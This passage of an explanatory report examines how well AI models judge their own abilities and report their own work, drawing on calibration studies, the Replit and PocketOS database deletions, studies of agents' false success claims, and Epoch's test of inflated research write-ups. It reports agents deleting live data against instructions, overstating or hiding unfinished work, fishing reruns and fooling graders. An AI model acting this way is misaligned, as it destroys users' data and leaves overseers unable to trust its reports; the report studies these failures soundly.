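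The training therefore seems to have taught the models something about their own abilities, whereas Moran and Whiting found little sign of such knowledge in their 20 models. But the correlations are modest, and one small model gives only a rough measure of how hard a problem is for language models in general. A better measure of difficulty might explain more of the decisions.

Even imperfect judgement can be useful. When Qwen3-4B answered the maths problems it had accepted and passed the rest to a much larger model, the pair got 80% right, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 86% for the large one alone.

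### Consistency is not accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what this type of training teaches models. They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of the training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Some of that gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the team asked the untrained models to state a number but read the trained models' confidence directly from their internal activity.

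On unfamiliar topics, however, the trained confidence followed accuracy less closely than it followed *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability.

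Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 97% probability to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. Its chance of answering correctly is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88. If its confidence follows consistency, it will be confident about a question it almost always gets wrong.

On real questions about medical topics outside the training, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed consistency (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted less than a 25% chance of success, the level of a random guess, even on questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could learn how well it usually did on that kind of problem. When Yax and colleagues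 took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency again.

Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model has no direct access to the truth, so it may be unable to tell a false belief it holds firmly from a true one. Consistency is still a useful clue, because a model that is good at a subject is usually consistent when it is right.

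This could also explain why Yang and colleagues' training carried over to other subjects. In their maths test, checking whether five of Qwen3-4B's answers agreed scored 0.78, almost as high as the trained model's 0.80. The trained model may have learned to predict that agreement without producing the five answers. Predicting agreement would help with any subject, except where the model makes the same mistake every time. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and both used models much smaller than commercial chatbots.

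### Where a model's knowledge ends

Researchers who forecast with language models need to know what a model has already learned. They often run a *backtest*, asking the model to forecast events that have already happened. For example, they might ask it to predict the inflation rate for June 2023 and compare the answer with the official figure. If that figure was in the model's training text, the model may reproduce it instead of predicting it, which would make it look like a better forecaster than it is.

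As a safeguard, researchers commonly use only events after the developer's stated knowledge cutoff, ask the model what it already knows, or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026 about the US economy, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

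In one version of each question, the model chose from three or four answers. In another, every answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. The team measured knowledge on 1,340 of the facts, which included 1,007 figures that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value and all 333 interest-rate decisions. Because rates stayed the same in most months, the team gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the score. Random guessing would score about 27%.

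| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, DeepSeek and GPT-4o understated their knowledge, while the two small Qwen models greatly overstated theirs. GPT-5's gap is slightly smaller than the table shows, because the second column covers all 2,226 facts and the first only 1,340. Judging by the paper's other figures, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340.

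GPT-5 was right much more often when it claimed to know the answer, so its claims were informative. But "I do not know" did not reliably mean that the answer was new to it. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then guessed the correct figure, $55.51, from the choices it was given.

That may be less contradictory than it sounds, since someone who vaguely remembers that Intel's shares were in the mid-fifties could honestly say they didn't know the price and still pick it from a list of four. But a vague memory of the outcome is enough to spoil a backtest, so the models' answers are still a bad filter.

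Telling the model to assume an earlier date didn't help. When GPT-5 had to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of its answers that described the outcome as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. The instruction led GPT-5 to present remembered outcomes as predictions. DeepSeek described outcomes as already known more often after the instruction, also with no real change in accuracy.

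The developer's stated cutoff was the most dependable of the three safeguards. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff, and its claims of knowledge stopped at the same point. Those claims therefore gave the right date overall, though GPT-5 was often wrong about individual facts. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its claims of knowledge continued until early 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. A researcher who relied on that date would lose ten quarters of usable test data but would avoid testing Llama on facts it had learned.

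Some of these dates depend on the team's threshold for counting something as known. With a different threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claimed knowledge grew from one quarter to six quarters, though Llama's stayed at six or seven. The questions also covered only American financial data, and models' claims may match their knowledge better for widely discussed events.

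### Which model is answering

A model that cannot tell which facts it has learned may also not know which model it is. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a post from 5 December 2026, Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were. The post describes its findings as "quick experimental results", so they are preliminary.

The models had no system prompt telling them which model they were, and they could give several weighted guesses. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

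Variengien also had models estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a much lighter model, gave similar estimates.

The models' estimates barely changed when Variengien let them search the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from a model working out its knowledge cutoff and concluding that it must have been released after that date. This inference is sensible but depends on the model finding the right cutoff. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 would have done well by this method, while Llama would have been off by almost two years.

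Variengien suspects that the models' descriptions of themselves come more from training text about earlier models than from their own behaviour, even though developers train them on huge numbers of difficult tasks.

### Too confident about tasks, too modest about the index

Variengien's models underestimated themselves, while all of Barkan and colleagues' were overconfident. These findings are compatible, because the two tests asked for different judgements.

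A model can estimate its chance of solving a programming problem from how difficult or familiar the problem looks. Estimating its index score requires information about which model it is and how recent models have scored. Much of that information may be newer than its training text, so it may base its estimate on the scores of older models. It could in principle calculate an index score from its chances on thousands of separate tasks, but a request for one number doesn't make it do so.

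A hypothetical model would score 160 on the index, but it guesses 145 because that was the score of the best model in its training text. It then estimates its chance of solving each of 100 programming problems. Its estimates average 80%, but it solves 65. It has underestimated its index score by 15 points and overestimated its success rate on the problems by 15 percentage points. The two errors have different causes and units, and correcting one would not correct the other.

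The models' age may also explain part of the difference. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. If models' abilities improve faster than their predictions rise, their overconfidence will shrink and eventually turn into underconfidence. Testing Claude Fable 5.2 on the 1,140 programming problems would show whether this has already happened.

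Variengien's result bears most directly on a reporter who asks a chatbot "What can you do?" The question gives the model no specific problem to read, so it has to describe its abilities in general. The system prompt may identify it as Claude Fable 5.2, but that helps little if the model has learned nothing about how Fable 5.2 performs. A modest answer is no more reliable than a boastful one, because it could easily describe an older, weaker model.

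Barkan and colleagues' results apply if the reporter asks the chatbot about a particular task, such as "How likely are you to find every date in this contract?" The answer would probably be somewhat informative, although the percentage might well be too high. But a reporter who has the contract can also ask the chatbot to list the dates and then check them.

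## What models say about finished work, compared with the records

An agent's report on finished work is easy to check against a log of its commands and the replies it got. People often skip the check because they use agents to avoid following every step.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building a web app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held a list of business executives.

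When Lemkin wanted the data back, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible, and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Lemkin then posted that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses.

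The agent also made other statements about the incident, and some are much easier to check than others.

| The agent's statement | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database. | Look for the database. | True. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. |
| A rollback was impossible. | Try one. | False. The rollback worked. |
| It had "panicked". | None. Nothing in a log would show panic. | Unknown |
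| The damage rated 95 out of 100. | Define the scale first. | Unclear, though Lemkin did get his data back. |

SFist (2025) put "panics" in its headline. Tom's Hardware reported both the panic and the score of 95, treating the score as a joke. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* stated as fact that there was "no ability to roll back the changes", but a few lines later it reported Masad's statement that Replit had backups.

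LatestLY and The Register used "lies" and "fibs" in their headlines, which assumes the agent knew that the rollback would work. Fortune (2025) was more careful and reported Lemkin's view that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Ignorance is the simpler explanation because, like Grok when users asked about its suspension, the agent may have had no information about the part of the product it was describing.

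The agent's admission of guilt probably made the rest of its account more believable. People tend to believe someone who admits to something that could get them fired, because few would make it up. But an agent loses nothing by confessing, and post-training encourages replies like an apology to an upset customer.

### The PocketOS confession

In April 2026, another agent's admission made headlines. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, in what Crane called a "written confession". The AI Incident Database,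 a public archive of AI failures, includes a PC Gamer story whose headline quotes the agent: "I violated every principle I was given".

The main admission was true, since the database was gone. But Crane thought other causes mattered more, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway let one command wipe a storage volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume. Its access tokens also had such broad permissions that an agent working in a test environment could reach live data. A list of broken rules leaves out these problems, so someone who read only the headline would want a better-behaved agent but wouldn't know to move the backups as well.

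Accounts of the recovery conflict. TechSpot reported that PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. ChatAI is the weaker source because it dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, which was a Saturday.

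### How often reports are wrong

Journalists pick out the disasters, so news stories can't show how often an agent's ordinary reports are wrong. Studies of large numbers of agent sessions give a better idea.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such cases after a second pass to remove poorly supported ones. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. Such problems became less frequent overall over the period studied, but the share involving false reports grew. The method misses every false report that the developer believed.

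Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that problem by drawing sessions at random. One researcher compared each of 435 reports with the log of the preceding work, and another verified the results. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the log contradicted or didn't support. Some of these claims may therefore have been true. The team also tested a detector on 2,356 claims, and its accuracy figures imply that about one in five of those claims was unfaithful.

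The team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's original request was still unfinished, and rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake. In another case, the agent said a to-do list had 14 items when it had 10.

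A log shows what an agent did, but not always whether the action worked, so Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' final messages with the state of a database. In one benchmark, agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds. If an agent tells the customer that a refund has gone through but the database contains no refund, Advani counts the attempt as a "false success". Of 1,730 failed attempts, 36% ended in a false success, 44% ended in some acknowledgement that the task wasn't done, and the rest were ambiguous.

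The rate of false reports was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Outside checks may discourage false reports, though telecoms tasks could differ in other ways. In a second benchmark, older models such as GPT-4o recorded each task as a success or a failure, and they recorded 75.8% of the failures as successes.

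These figures are shares of failed tasks, but the share of success claims that are false also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent claims success on every task it completes and on 45% of those it fails. If it completes 80 tasks out of 100, it claims 89 successes, and 9 of those claims (10%) are false. If it completes only 20, it claims 56 successes, and 36 of those (64%) are false. An agent's reports are therefore least reliable on tasks near the limit of its ability, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about.

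Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 recent models on the tedious but possible job of reviewing every file in a collection small enough for the model to take in at once. The scoring was lenient, giving an agent credit for a file if the log showed that it had seen a single line unique to that file. Even so, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate for these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

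The team had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed more (77%), but their users knew to look again.

These rates are high partly by design. Smyth and colleagues used large collections because simpler ones "did not reliably elicit the behavior". They developed the tests mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The log recorded which files each agent had opened, but another language model judged whether the agent's report had claimed full coverage.

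Some agents pass parts of a job to subagents, which report back to the main agent. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to do this, the agents opened more files, but their reports on reviews they still left incomplete were no more honest. Among the Claude models, misleading reports became more common. The main agent may see only what a subagent reported, so it has the same problem as a human reader. The researchers quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

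The four studies' headline rates can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different.

| Study | Share of what? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 problems that developers raised | 22.58% involved a false report |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 435 randomly chosen reports | 37.24% had at least one unfaithful claim |
| Advani | 1,730 failed customer-service tasks | 36% ended with a false claim of success |
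| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80.4% claimed to be complete or hid the gap |

### Inflated research results

False reports are harder to spot in research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI got around this by asking models to invent something that people had recently invented but the models didn't know about. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. They had to develop a new post-training method, which Epoch compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

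On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The method also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and excluded parts that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed it did.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the random differences between them. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, even if the method does nothing. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all.

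The write-ups also described the methods in detail without saying that the methods did little or were not new. Owen and Bye concede that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reader who checked each sentence might find nothing wrong. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently learned about SDPO in training, scored higher by partly rebuilding it but didn't mention SDPO in its submission.

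Epoch tested only one research problem, so its percentages are a poor guide to AI research in general. But the write-ups show why a company's claim that AI is automating its research needs more evidence than the AI's own account. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which took up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

### Training models to admit failures

AI companies have known for some time that models make false reports about their work. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3 that claimed to have run code although it couldn't run any. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI traced o3's false claims to its training, in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If a grader can't tell whether a model ran the code, a model that only claims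 to have run it gets the same reward as one that did.

OpenAI responded by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading. The training did not solve the problem, though it may have helped; there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model answers a user and then writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and assesses whether it followed them. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission.

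In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, whether or not the counts are right, which can fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model admits that the counts are wrong. When OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both answers and confessions, the model became better at fooling it with answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward for a confession, because a model that cheated can point to how it cheated, and a grader can check that more easily than the whole answer.

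OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the share of lapses it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be about one in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of cases and almost half if it misbehaved in 10%.

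In most cases where a model failed to confess, it hadn't recognised that it had done anything wrong. Rewarding a model for reporting what it knows doesn't inform it of errors it has missed. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback and the report by the agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository were probably both mistakes of this kind, so an honest confession from either agent would have repeated the mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess truthfully to what it is asked about and still leave out a problem that nobody asked about.

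The PocketOS "confession" was a reply to a customer, and nobody had scored it for honesty, so it has little in common with OpenAI's method beyond the name.

### Claude's estimates of the time it saves

Economists want to know how much time AI saves, but nobody can follow millions of chatbot users with a stopwatch. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude's judgement instead. Anthropic took 100,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid individual plans and had Claude make two estimates from each transcript: how long a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI, and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. The formula for the saving is:

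time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Claude estimated that some curriculum-writing tasks would have taken 4.5 hours without AI and took 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%. On average, it estimated that tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and that the saving was about 80%. METR (2026) applied the same idea to transcripts from coding agents, but expressed the result as the ratio of time without AI to time with it, so an 80% saving becomes a factor of five.

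The wording of the prompt biases Claude's first estimate. Claude has to estimate how long a professional would need for "the tasks done by the Assistant", even if the assistant failed to do them. If Claude gives a wrong answer to a question that would have taken an expert two hours, the method can still count two hours of work.

To turn these estimates into a national figure, Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median times for each task. It then gave each task a weight based on how much of the occupation's working time it takes up and how much of the country's total wages the occupation earns. The wage data came from official statistics, but the division of working time was another of Claude's estimates. Claude put writing and maintaining code at 23% of a programmer's time, for instance. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as having no gain. Roughly,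 the calculation is:

annual growth ≈ 1/10 × the sum over all tasks of (occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

Anthropic's calculation gave an extra 1.8% of labour productivity growth a year, enough to double the US growth rate since 2019. AI would add roughly that much if it saved 80% of the time on 11% of the country's work, weighted by pay, and none on the rest: 1/10 × 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.018. The 1/10 spreads the gain over the ten years that Anthropic assumed AI would take to reach everyone, and ln 5, or about 1.61, is the term for an 80% saving. Anthropic did not present the figure as a forecast, partly because it is based on the assumption that AI will not improve for ten years.

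Press coverage was not always clear about where the times came from. Claude estimated the time savings reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, although the conversations themselves were real-world data. TIME called the method "unorthodox" and told readers to treat the numbers with great caution.

### What Anthropic checked

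In the first of two tests of the estimates, Anthropic reworded the prompt and repeated the estimates on 1,800 conversations. The results correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording made little difference to which tasks Claude rated as long.

The second test compared Claude's estimates with the times developers recorded for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' advance estimates. Claude did well considering that it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the whole project. The gap was wider when Anthropic compared the logarithms of the times, with correlations of 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and its estimates were too high overall.

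This test covered only software work, while the productivity estimate also covers the work of lawyers, teachers and managers. It also used short task descriptions instead of conversations, and a different prompt. Most importantly, it tested only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Anthropic did not check Claude's estimates of how long users had spent with AI against any record. That time should include any corrections users made to Claude's work after the conversation, which Claude can't see.

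As with exposure scores, a correlation can't show whether the overall level is right. If Claude's estimates of the time without AI were all double the true values, both correlations would be unchanged, but a true saving of 60% would look like 80%. If every task were off by that much, the correct national figure would be about 1.0% a year instead of 1.8%.

Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates. It also notes that randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI have typically found smaller time savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases found that people took longer with AI. Those trials often used older models, so they don't prove that the 80% estimate is too high, but they are a reason to doubt it.

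### Counting failed tasks

In its later Economic Index reports, Anthropic also had Claude judge whether tasks had succeeded. The fourth report covers two million conversations, half from the Claude app and half from developers' programs. Complex tasks had larger speed-ups but lower success rates, according to a summary titled *Anthropic Economic Index*. Taking success into account reduced the national estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post on the blog of gend.co, an AI vendor.

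The size of such a correction depends on how much time a failure wastes. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, and Claude succeeds 60% of the time.

| Treatment of failures | Calculation | Average gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | ln(60 ÷ 12) | 1.61 |
| Count each failure as no gain | 0.6 × 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Include the wasted time | ln(60 ÷ 36) | 0.51 |

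In the last row, the user spends 12 minutes on every attempt and then does the failed 40% by hand, for an average of 36 minutes. The second row doesn't include any time lost to failed attempts. Real cases could be worse than the last row if the user doesn't notice the failure.

The correction also depends on Claude recognising failures, and models are not always good at this. Advani had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, read customer-service transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed its task. None achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on unseen tasks.

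Newer models with better instructions seem to do much better. When Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common types of false claim to look for, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. But GPT-6 Astra had a log of the work to compare with each report, whereas a transcript from the Claude app may end when the user copies out an answer, long before anyone finds out that the answer was wrong.

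The strongest argument for having Claude make these judgements is that people could correct them with a checked sample, just as they could correct exposure ratings. Randomised trials are expensive and cover only a few kinds of work, while Claude can read 100,000 transcripts on every subject people bring to it. Researchers can use inaccurate estimates if they know the size of the error. If a random sample showed an average gain of 0.8 on the log scale where Claude had estimated 1.6, Anthropic could halve its national figure.

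Anthropic's test on software tasks is a first step towards this. It supports using Claude's estimates to tell longer software tasks from shorter ones, but it doesn't support the 1.8% figure, which depends on the actual size of the savings across the whole economy. To track changes over time, Anthropic would also need to avoid the problem Indeed had when it switched raters between editions.

A proper check would need a random sample of users from many occupations, their actual working times, and a judgement from someone other than Claude on whether the work was usable. Anthropic has users who have agreed to share their conversations for research, and it could ask some of them how long the work took and whether they had to redo it.

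## How self-descriptions feed back into capability estimates

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot, asked whether AI can do bookkeeping, answered yes. A year later, another newspaper asks a newer chatbot, whose training text includes the first article, and gets the same answer. The second answer may partly repeat the first, even though it looks like confirmation. This is *circularity*, where an estimate of AI ability rests on evidence that the estimate, or its sources, helped to produce.

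A model's statement can come back as evidence by at least four routes. In the table, "shown" means researchers have documented the effect in real models or publications, "plausible" means experiments support some of the steps, and "untested" means no one seems to have studied the loop directly.

| Route | Steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | People write about AI. The text goes into the next model's training. That model describes itself in similar terms, and people quote it. | Plausible |
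| Citation | A model rates tasks. Researchers reuse the ratings as data. Later studies and headlines give the result without mentioning the model. | Shown |
| Marking | A model does some work. The same model or a close relative marks it. The mark goes into a benchmark score. | Shown, but the size of the effect varies widely |
| Forecasting | An AI forecaster predicts AI progress. People and markets act on the prediction. The next AI forecaster uses their opinions and prices as evidence. | Untested |

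### Training text about AI

In an invented example of the first route, hundreds of articles in 2024 report that chatbots can't read doctors' handwriting. A developer trains a new model on text that includes those articles. The model can read the handwriting, but when a reporter asks, it replies that it struggles to. The reporter prints the answer, which goes into the training text for the next model. Each time this happens, the claim becomes more common, although nobody has tested it since 2024.

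The best evidence for the middle of this chain concerns behaviour rather than ability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and for the second they filtered out most of the text about AI. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

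The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. Some scenarios matched the added documents, and others came from textbook material that the team had kept out of those documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
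|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the small rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret, and it did not extend to the other scenarios. The effect of the good examples is much clearer, and it survived post-training. When a prompt told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. What a model learns about AI in pretraining can therefore last, but post-training can also reverse it.

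Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling because the model comes to behave as the text describes. This is only partly true of descriptions of ability. A model can make an understatement come true by refusing a task it could have done, but it can't gain an ability by claiming to have it, and a test would expose the false claim.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding documents about AI to a model's training data changes its claims about its own abilities. A researcher could train two identical models, adding documents to one model's training data that say AI is bad at reading handwriting. The researcher would then ask both models how well they read handwriting and test them on it. If the added documents changed the model's answer but not its test score, the experiment would confirm what is now only plausible, that training text can change how a model describes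 an ability without changing the ability itself.

Other results suggest that models' ideas of themselves come from what people write and are easy to change. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), researchers asked models which model had written a text. The models named the GPT or Claude family in 97.7% of their guesses, and most rarely named themselves. One explanation is that people write about GPT and Claude far more than about other models. *The Artificial Self* describes experiments in which telling an AI to adopt a different identity, such as that of a whole model family, could change its actions as much as giving it different goals.

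### Why old text can make a model too modest

Training text about AI is always out of date. Suppose half the articles about AI in a model's training text are at least a year old when the developer stops collecting text. The developer releases the model three months later, and a reporter interviews it six months after that. By then, half the articles are at least 21 months old, and the systems they describe are older still. If AI has improved a great deal since then, a model that repeats what the articles say will understate its own abilities.

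Variengien suggests that descriptions of older models explain why recent Claude and OpenAI models guessed low when estimating their own index scores. Models may also understate their abilities for other reasons. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 often denied knowing a financial fact that it then picked correctly from a list, which descriptions of older models don't obviously explain.

A model trained mostly on product announcements, optimistic forecasts and science fiction might instead overstate its abilities, because these texts describe abilities that no system had when they were written. The direction of the error therefore depends on the mix of text a model was trained on.

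A model that could accurately observe its own workings could correct for what it had read. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show this ability. In the first, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the second, models detected tampering with their internal states but could not reliably distinguish it from tampering with the input. They concluded that current evidence does not establish that models monitor themselves. Models may still have some self-knowledge, as the small models that Yang and colleagues trained to judge their own abilities seem to, but there is little reason to expect it to offset the influence of years of old articles.

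### Ratings that lose their rater

The second route needs only ordinary citation. Lund and colleagues mapped studies that use the exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs", which came from GPT-4 and human raters. One branch of their map has three steps:

1. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues publish the scores.
2. Two later studies build on them. One is by Manning and colleagues, and the other is by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic.
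3. In 2026, a study by Heck and colleagues cites those two studies but not the original.

A reader tracing the scores to their source has to go back two papers to learn that a language model did some of the rating. Later papers can also omit the original caveats.

The Senate staff's report is the most direct example of a model's ratings becoming a headline. The staff used GPT-4.1's ratings to estimate 97 million displaced jobs, and Axios ran the headline "AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds". The article mentioned ChatGPT, but the headline credits the finding to the Senate report, so anyone who repeats only the headline presents a model's opinion as the result of a Senate study.

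Researchers also cite exposure figures without saying who or what rated the tasks. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink introduce their own index, they write that Eloundou and colleagues find roughly 80% of the US workforce has at least 10% of its tasks exposed. They don't say there that the scores are judgements, or who made them. The omission does little harm here, since Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results. But the sentence would read the same if GPT-4 alone had produced the figure. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, which also comes from model raters, is online, and other researchers can cite it without mentioning how it was made.

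Losing the rater's name becomes circular when someone treats two studies that share the same ratings as independent confirmation of each other, or when the headline enters the training text of a model that later rates the same jobs. Double-counting the ratings is easy to do by accident, because the studies' reference lists may not overlap. The training case combines this route with the first one and is just as hard to demonstrate.

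### Models that mark their own work

Benchmarks whose answers are essays or conversations often use a language model, called a *judge*, to grade those answers. If the judge is also the model being tested, the published score looks like measured performance but is partly the model's assessment of itself.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own work without good reason. It is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around this by using tasks that a computer program can mark. They looked only at answers that had failed a requirement and calculated:

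self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

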